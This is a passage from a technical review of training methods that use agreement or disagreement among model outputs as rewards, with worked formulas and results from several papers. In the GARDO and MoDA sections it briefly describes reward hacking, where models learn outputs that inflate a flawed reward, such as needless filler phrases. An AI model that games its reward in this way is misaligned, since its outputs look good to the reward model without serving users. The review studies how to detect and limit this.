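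This agreement holds for individual updates, but over a full run, training on true labels still produced the better model. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail when many questions trigger the same misconception, or when training repeats the same questions until errors build up.

### When exploration prevents collapse

Developers often try to prevent collapse by adding a term meant to keep the policy spread over several answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses how strong this term must be, using a model of a policy's answers to a single question. If the term is too weak, the policy always collapses onto one answer, and if it is strong enough, the policy always stays spread out. At intermediate strengths, the outcome depends on where the policy starts.

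In one version of the model, each sample's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and the extra term pulls the policy towards giving all answers equally often. With ten possible answers, collapse is certain if the term's strength is below 0.1 and impossible if it is above about 0.28. Between those values, preventing collapse takes a strength of about 0.18 if the leading answer starts at 20 per cent and 0.23 if it starts at 30 per cent, assuming the other answers are equally likely. A weaker term is therefore enough early in training. Raising the sampling temperature, a common way to get more varied outputs, changes only how fast the policy collapses.

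A bonus for rare answers shows why the details of the training algorithm matter. Let each sample's bonus be −c × log(share of the group that gave the same answer). Near collapse, a group of G samples has G − 1 supporters and one dissenter. The dissenter's bonus is larger by

c × (log G − log(G/(G − 1))) = c × log(G − 1).

The supporters' majority reward is 1 higher than the dissenter's. If the developer adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the division rescales both gaps equally. The dissenter then has the higher total reward when c is above 1/log(G − 1), or 0.51 for a group of eight.

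If the developer adds the bonus after the division, GRPO has already magnified the majority reward. In a group of eight, the supporters' advantage is +0.38 and the dissenter's is −2.65, a gap of 3.02 instead of 1. The bonus then needs a c of about 1.55 to rescue a nearly collapsed policy, or about 1.38 if the policy is still spread out. A bonus that is large enough before the division can therefore be too small after it.

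Hwang and Hwang tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95 per cent of the model's answers were the same, and excluded problems that were nearly collapsed at the start. Without a bonus, 66 to 79 per cent of the remaining problems had collapsed after 200 steps. Applying a bonus with c = 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2 per cent, while applying the same bonus after the division gave 62 to 77 per cent.

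The bonus prevented collapse but made individual samples less accurate. At least one of 32 samples was correct for 71 per cent of the problems with the bonus, compared with 56 per cent without it, but a single sample was correct only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without it. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 57 per cent with the bonus and 53 per cent without it. The model had scored 60 per cent before any majority training, so even with the bonus, that training made the samples slightly less useful for selection by a reward model.

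The bonus also cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their one-question model, any term that treats all answers alike leaves their ranking by probability unchanged. Correcting the majority requires some other signal of which answer is right.

### Agreement among different models

Votes from other models are one possible source of that information. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different companies. Four answers from one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes, and four answers from different companies' models to about 1.7.

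Liu also used this agreement for training, using a simpler method than reinforcement learning. A model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. For each question, Liu kept up to two solutions whose answers matched a target, then trained the model to imitate them. The target was the model's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the true answer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

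| Model and target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B, consensus of other models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B, true answers | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |
| 1.5B, own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, consensus of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, true answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

Rewarding the 7-billion-parameter model for agreeing with the consensus of other models raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 8.5 points, compared with 9.0 for its own majority answer and 10.5 for true answers. There is therefore no sign that the other models helped it on that test. They did help the smaller model on MATH-500, where its own votes were less reliable, but its accuracy on the other two tests fell slightly.

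Liu ran each version only once, and some of the results look noisy. On GSM8K, for instance, the larger model gained more from either kind of vote than from the true answers. The smaller model had instruction training and the larger one did not, so size may not explain the difference between them.

Different models can also share a mistake. Four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 graduate science questions. Two of these were grading errors. In one of the others, all four models gave an energy per mole, but the answer key gave it per gram. Training on their consensus would reinforce the per-mole convention.

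### Votes propose and a proof checker decides

A majority vote can also choose which answer to check with a more reliable method. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics. The model samples eight solutions to each question, and only the most common answer is checked, which reduces computation. Software translates the question and that answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and searches for a proof. If it finds one, the solutions with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0.

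If the proof attempt fails, the answer may be wrong, or the software may only have failed to translate or prove it. JURY-RL then gives the majority answer a reward near zero and compares the remaining answers with each other. Suppose five samples give the answer A, two give B and one gives C. The rewards are about −0.002 for A, +0.108 for B and −0.204 for C, which GRPO converts to advantages of roughly 0, +1.2 and −2.3.

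This fallback still rewards agreement, but among the minority. If C is the correct answer, it gets the heaviest penalty. If all eight samples agree on an answer that Lean cannot verify, every reward is zero, so the method does not correct a unanimous mistake.

The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
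|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof check, no reward if it fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof check, majority rewarded if it fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL roughly matched training on correct answers and beat majority voting with all three models. When the models had several attempts at each mathematics problem, it beat training on correct answers by 1.6 to 4.1 points.

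In one row of the table, the majority answer earns its reward whether or not the proof succeeds. The reward is therefore the same as in plain majority voting, yet the scores were 4 points lower for one model and 7 points lower for another. Either the runs differed in some other way, or majority training varies greatly from run to run, perhaps because only some runs collapse. Either explanation makes JURY-RL's lead of 1 to 3 points over majority voting less certain.

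The proof check also accepts some wrong answers. Of the answers it accepted during training, 84.5 per cent were correct, compared with 75.9 per cent for a language model acting as judge. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the errors to the steps before the proof, such as translation. Lean can correctly prove a statement that does not match the original question.

### Questions with more than one good answer

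All these methods treat minority answers as probable mistakes, which makes sense for problems with one correct answer, such as a sum. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies questions with several correct answers, such as finding every causal diagram that fits a set of observations. A rare answer to such a question may be an error or a valid alternative, and we cannot tell which from its frequency.

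The table shows the share of valid answers that an 8-billion-parameter model found. For each question, the model had as many attempts as the largest number of valid answers to any question in the task. The paper's method asks the model to check each different answer against the question, then gives extra reward to rare answers that pass. The comparison that uses true labels also rewards rare correct answers.

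| Task | Majority reward | Checking each answer | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 36.9% | 61.7% | 65.2% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 9.1% | 57.1% | 54.5% |
| Logical expressions | 26.0% | 48.0% | 46.5% |

In several of the tests on three-dimensional structures, almost every answer was correct after majority training, but the model kept giving the same one. Measured by accuracy alone, the training would have looked successful. On a separate set of mathematics questions, the model found 44.3 per cent of the valid answers after training with rewards based on checking each answer, compared with 34.4 per cent after training with majority rewards. It had found more before either kind of training.

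Open-ended tasks may have no correct answer to check against. Suppose a model answers the earlier question about the greatest thing ever with "Love" 40 per cent of the time, "Freedom" 35 per cent and "Hope" 25 per cent. Majority training gives "Love" an advantage of +1.22 and the other two −0.82, and if training continues, the model will say only "Love". The rewards would be the same if "Love" were correct and the other two answers were wrong.

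Votes are also hard to count for essays and stories, because no two samples match exactly. He et al. note that many general tasks lack a suitable way to count votes. Developers can group outputs by meaning and reward the largest group, but that favours the most common idea. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) avoids voting and combines pairwise comparisons of quality with a reward for outputs that differ in meaning.

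On a question of taste, a larger number of independent voters would identify the most popular answer more reliably, but training on that answer would still remove the others.

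## Methods that preserve variation or make use of disagreement

Developers can protect minority answers by keeping a set of reward functions, or by conditioning the policy on the qualities for which each output is preferred. Other methods keep a single reward function but change how strongly training optimises it, or for which outputs. A separate line of work uses disagreement between models to decide what information to collect next.

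### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's outputs, which is high when the policy writes things that the reference model considers unlikely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two parts separate weights. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises

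average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref).

Setting α equal to β gives the usual objective. The optimal policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y) / α) / constant,

and the same steps that lead to DPO give a loss on preference pairs:

−log σ(α log(π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)) − β log(π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))).

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first of two answers, the reference model gives both answers the same probability, and β is 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the majority's answer.

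| α | α/β | Majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 94.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 80% |

In this example, raising β to 1 in ordinary training would also give 80 per cent. The split matters when the reference model strongly favours one answer. If it gives the majority's answer 95 per cent of the time, ordinary training with β = 1 raises that to 98.7 per cent, while α = 1 with β = 0.1 lowers it to 84.3 per cent.

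Matching the population in this way works for two answers, but with more than two it may not give people their favourites. In the earlier example, where everyone's second choice was a bland output, setting α = 1 with equal starting probabilities lowers that output's share from over 99 per cent to about 40 per cent, but it is still the most common output.

A larger α also weakens the reference model's influence, which helps maintain quality. At α/β = 2, a text that is 10,000 times less likely under the reference model than another with the same reward becomes only 100 times less likely. The effect resembles raising the sampling temperature, but it applies to whole outputs. Ordinary temperature applies to each token separately, so one improbable word can derail the rest of the output. At a temperature of 1.4, a DPO model asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor drifted into fragments of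 code.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a public set of preference pairs and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. With soft preference learning, quality still fell as diversity rose, but the trade-off was better than with DPO at a raised temperature on all nine plots. On six of them, it was also better than with DPO using more refined sampling methods.

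The trade-off was clearer in mathematics. On the hardest problems from GSM8K, soft preference learning with 128 attempts beat standard DPO by 10 per cent, and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The more diverse models also did worse with only one attempt.

Slocum and colleagues do not recommend full proportional representation. In their preference data, annotators disagreed on 37 per cent of pairs, and much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, favouring the majority removes noise. The best α therefore depends on how much of the disagreement is error, which the method cannot determine.

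The entropy term can also reward a policy for rewording one answer or producing nonsense, because it measures variety in text rather than in ideas. As the temperature rose, the distance between the answers' embeddings kept growing even as quality fell, but a language model's ratings of how much their content differed eventually declined.

### Rewarding difference above a quality threshold

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), rewards differences in meaning directly. During training, the language model answers each prompt six times, with the instruction "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. Each answer i earns

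λ₁qᵢ + λ₂gᵢdᵢ − penalties,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and

- qᵢ is a quality reward from a reward model, which levels off for very high scores;
- gᵢ, the gate, is 1 if the reward model's score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise;
- dᵢ is the distance in meaning to the most similar of the other five answers.

The penalties cover excessive length, the wrong language and mentions of the role. Because diversity is measured against the nearest answer, two near-copies both score almost nothing for it, however unusual the other four are.

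The threshold depends on the prompt. Before training, the reward model scores five answers from the original model, and the threshold is

lowest score + a × (highest score − mean score).

If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is 3. Even if a were 1, the threshold would be 4, the original model's average. The gate therefore excludes poor answers, but answers do not have to be unusually good to pass.

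The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with and without written reasoning before each answer. DivPO, an earlier method, applies DPO to pairs in which the preferred response is rare and good and the rejected one is common and worse. The diversity figures are averages over four tasks, three of which have their own quality scores: NoveltyBench (open-ended prompts), HypoBench (explaining a dataset) and PreScience (proposing a research paper).

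| Model | Embedding distance | Vendi score | NoveltyBench quality | HypoBench quality | PreScience quality | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.164 | 2.01 | 4.58 | 4.03 | 4.25 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 2.79 | 4.87 | 3.89 | 3.96 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 3.90 | 5.47 | 3.80 | 3.96 | 73.2% |
| Original, with reasoning | 0.174 | 2.10 | 4.90 | 3.93 | 3.79 | 75.8% |
| MoDA, with reasoning | 0.695 | 6.71 | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.68 | 76.8% |

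MoDA roughly doubled the effective number of different answers without reasoning and tripled it with reasoning. Quality fell slightly on HypoBench and PreScience in both settings. On NoveltyBench, quality rose without reasoning but fell by almost a third with reasoning.

The accuracy tests used ordinary prompts with no role, where the model gives a single answer, so the gains in general accuracy do not show that the varied answers were good. For the fourth diversity task, the paper also reports this general accuracy instead of answer quality. Its claim that MoDA is best on quality and diversity together therefore combines measurements from two ways of using the model.

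One set of sample answers shows both the benefit and the risk. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA named six different books, but three of the titles began with "The Night" and a fourth was *The Midnight Library*. Some of these fit the request less well than the original answer.

The gate matters because a model can make its answers more varied without keeping them good. Training on diversity alone gave the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Adding quality and diversity together with fixed weights gave only a modest gain in diversity at a weight of 1, and hurt accuracy at 10 and 100. Even with the gate, quality sometimes fell because the model mixed languages, but adding a penalty for this fixed the problem.

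A gate also depends on the quality of its reward model. The reward model used here favours long answers, and a GLM model trained with MoDA learned to open with needless phrases such as "As a model". Removing these openings raised its NoveltyBench quality from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it had before training.

### Restraining only suspicious images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, start from the observation that a KL penalty slows learning on every output, although only outputs with misleading rewards need it. They train image generators on one main reward, such as GenEval, and apply the penalty to roughly a tenth of the images in each batch. To choose them, they calculate

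suspicion = win rate on the main reward − average win rate on two other reward models.

An image's win rate is the share of other images in the batch that it beats. The policy is not trained to raise scores from the other two reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward.

He, Ye and colleagues describe this as disagreement within an ensemble, but the formula captures disagreement only when the main reward ranks an image higher than the other two do on average. An image that beats 95 per cent of the others on the main reward and averages 25 per cent on the other two has a suspicion of 0.70, so it is probably penalised. If the figures are 20 and 90 per cent, suspicion is −0.70 and the image is not penalised. An image at 50 per cent on the main reward, and at 90 and 10 per cent on the other two, has a suspicion of zero even though the rewards conflict. A variance penalty would treat all three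 images as uncertain.

The one-sided rule suits reward hacking, which inflates only the main reward. It can still apply by mistake to a real trade-off, such as a plain picture with exactly the right objects. The effect is mild because the picture keeps its reward and the rule only adds a pull towards the reference model. The method resets the reference model to the current policy at least every 100 steps, so the pull never holds the policy near its starting point for long.

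To preserve variety, the method then rescales each image's GRPO advantage:

new advantage = advantage × dᵢ if the advantage is positive, and unchanged otherwise.

Here dᵢ is the distance to the most similar image for the same prompt, according to DINOv3, a general image-recognition model. If two good images have equal advantages but distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the second ends up with three times the advantage of the first. The formula does not reward bad images for being unusual. As written, it shrinks most positive advantages, though the paper calls this amplification. Unusual images only have their advantages shrunk less, because distances between images for one prompt averaged about 0.2 in the paper's tests.

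The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. Training did not use HPSv3 or PickScore. Diversity is the average DINOv3 distance, multiplied by 100.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
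| GARDO without the rescaling | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unrestrained training while lowering the other scores much less, and its images were more varied than the original model's. Its HPSv3 score was 0.43 points below the original model's. With the ordinary KL penalty, the model preserved quality better but learned the task more slowly. The last two rows are a fairer test of a diversity method than most comparisons, because the GenEval scores are equal.

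The gain in diversity was smaller in other settings. When the main reward measured the accuracy of text in images, diversity ended at 21.60, just below the original. With a different training algorithm, it fell to 14.57, still above the 11.78 for that algorithm without a KL penalty.

The diversity bonus and the evaluation of diversity both use DINOv3, so a policy could score well on both by varying backgrounds or adding odd details that DINOv3 detects but people do not value. Requiring a positive advantage for the bonus is a weak safeguard when the main reward checks only objects or spelling, because a strange, ugly image with the right objects can still qualify. Measuring variety with human ratings or a different image model would test for this problem.

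### Choosing which comparisons to label

Developers can also use disagreement to find where more data would help. In query by committee, several models predict the label for each candidate, and the developer collects labels for the candidates on which the predictions differ most.

Suppose five reward models each predict a 50 per cent chance that people will prefer the first of two summaries. The predictions agree that opinion is evenly split, so another label would add little information. For a second pair, the models predict 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average is again 50 per cent, but the predictions disagree about what people prefer, so another label would help. The variance of the predicted probabilities is 0 for the first pair and 0.08 for the second. In principle, this variance distinguishes uncertainty about people's preferences from a real division among people.

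Early results with language models were disappointing. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models to compare summaries of Reddit posts, using up to 4,096 labels. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and took the label for the one on which the models' predictions varied most. Over five training seeds, this method did no better than choosing at random. A similar method had worked in about three-quarters of simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

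To find out why, they built an artificial judge whose true probabilities they knew. The correlation between an ensemble's variance and its actual error was about 0.25 with three models and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42. They suspected the models were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained model. This explanation fits the later finding that ensembles with different pretraining seeds work better. Choosing only among existing pairs of summaries may also have limited the method's benefit.

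*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. The researchers added 100 small scoring networks to one 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each network includes a random part that training never changes, which helps keep the networks' predictions different where data are scarce. For every prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the system sends the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference to be labelled.

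With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the reward model and policy continuously as labels arrived, which helped even when the system chose pairs at random. Choosing pairs by variance added another large improvement. The paper also extrapolates to a 1,000-fold saving in labels at one million labels.

The chosen pairs tended to differ in substance. When the prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral", while the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." However, a single reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and evaluated the final policies. The experiment shows that disagreement can help a system learn one reward model's preferences quickly, but it doesn't show what happens when people disagree.

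Random selection remains competitive with active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) points out that simple baselines can do surprisingly well with strong pretrained models, and questions how much active selection adds when the current policy already produces varied and relevant answers.

The 2026 pilot by Afrin and Shihab was inconclusive about whether training on disagreement helps. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model three rounds of DPO, either on prompts on which their judges disagreed or on the same number of random prompts. A separate judge rated the disagreement-trained model higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 points in three paired runs. The average difference was 0.023, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three runs are too few for the exact test they used, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25 even when all three differences are positive.

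The pilot also lacked the outside labels that make query by committee useful. It used disagreement among its judges to select prompts, then took the preference labels from the average of the same judges. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes an alternative in which a stronger language model judges the uncertain pairs and training uses its verdicts immediately. This helps only if the stronger judge does not share the reward model's mistakes.

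### Writing questions that divide solvers

Some systems train one model to write mathematics questions and another to solve them. One of these, R-Zero, rewards the question writer when the solver gives conflicting answers to the same question. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The question writer therefore gets no reward when the solver gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

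Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, added a reward for disagreement among three solvers. Two were the same Qwen model at different sampling temperatures, and the third was a small Llama model. Each gives ten answers, and its most common answer becomes its vote. The extra reward is

entropy of the three votes / log 3,

which is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 for a two-to-one split and 1 if all three differ. It enters the total with a weight of 0.5, alongside the original reward.

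After training on the resulting questions, a 4-billion-parameter solver scored 60.4 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 59.2 per cent for R-Zero. The average gain across three sets of competition problems was 1.34 points, while accuracy on the easier GSM8K fell by 0.60 points. The comparison is biased towards the new reward because the R-Zero model came from the first round of training, and the new method ran a further round. A second round of ordinary R-Zero might have produced a similar gain.

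Questions that divide solvers are also the hardest to label automatically. The solver learns from majority votes, but when all three models give different answers, a vote cannot identify which, if any, is right. A badly worded question can also earn the full reward. Selvendran and Zhang report that the accuracy of R-Zero's own majority labels fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds. They tested their reward for only one round, so it is unclear whether it would slow or speed up this decline.

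### When to penalise disagreement and when to seek it

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, computes a lower and an upper estimate from an ensemble's scores. The lower estimate is the mean minus c standard deviations, as in the conservative rule described earlier, and the upper estimate is the mean plus c standard deviations.

Suppose a familiar answer has a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while an unusual one has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1. With c = 1, the lower estimates are 2.8 and 1.8, so the familiar answer ranks first. The upper estimates are 3.2 and 3.8, so the unusual answer ranks first. Either ranking can be sensible, depending on what it is used for.

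If the developer has to send one answer to a user now, the familiar one is the better choice, because it is worth 3 points while the unusual one averages 2.8 and is more likely to be bad. But suppose the unusual answer is equally likely to be worth 3.8 or 1.8, and a label would reveal which. The developer would then use the unusual answer if it was worth 3.8 and the familiar one otherwise, for an average of 3.4. The label adds 0.4 points each time the developer can reuse the result. If the unusual answer were certain to be worth 2.8, the label would add nothing. Disagreement makes the label useful here because the developer can discard the unusual answer if it turns out to be bad.

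Optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that some reward models overrate, which strengthens the case for caution in deployment. During data collection, the same tendency is useful because it brings these outputs to annotators, whose labels can correct the reward models before the policy learns to rely on their errors. A developer can therefore select outputs on which the reward models disagree for labelling, while penalising those outputs in the policy's reward.

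This reasoning assumes that more labels will resolve the disagreement. If reward models conflict because they learned from groups with different tastes, another label mostly shows which group the annotator belongs to. A bonus for disagreement would keep directing labels to the same dispute, and a penalty for it would steer the policy away from answers that one group loves. Recording who gave each label would let the developer recognise such cases and keep both answers available.
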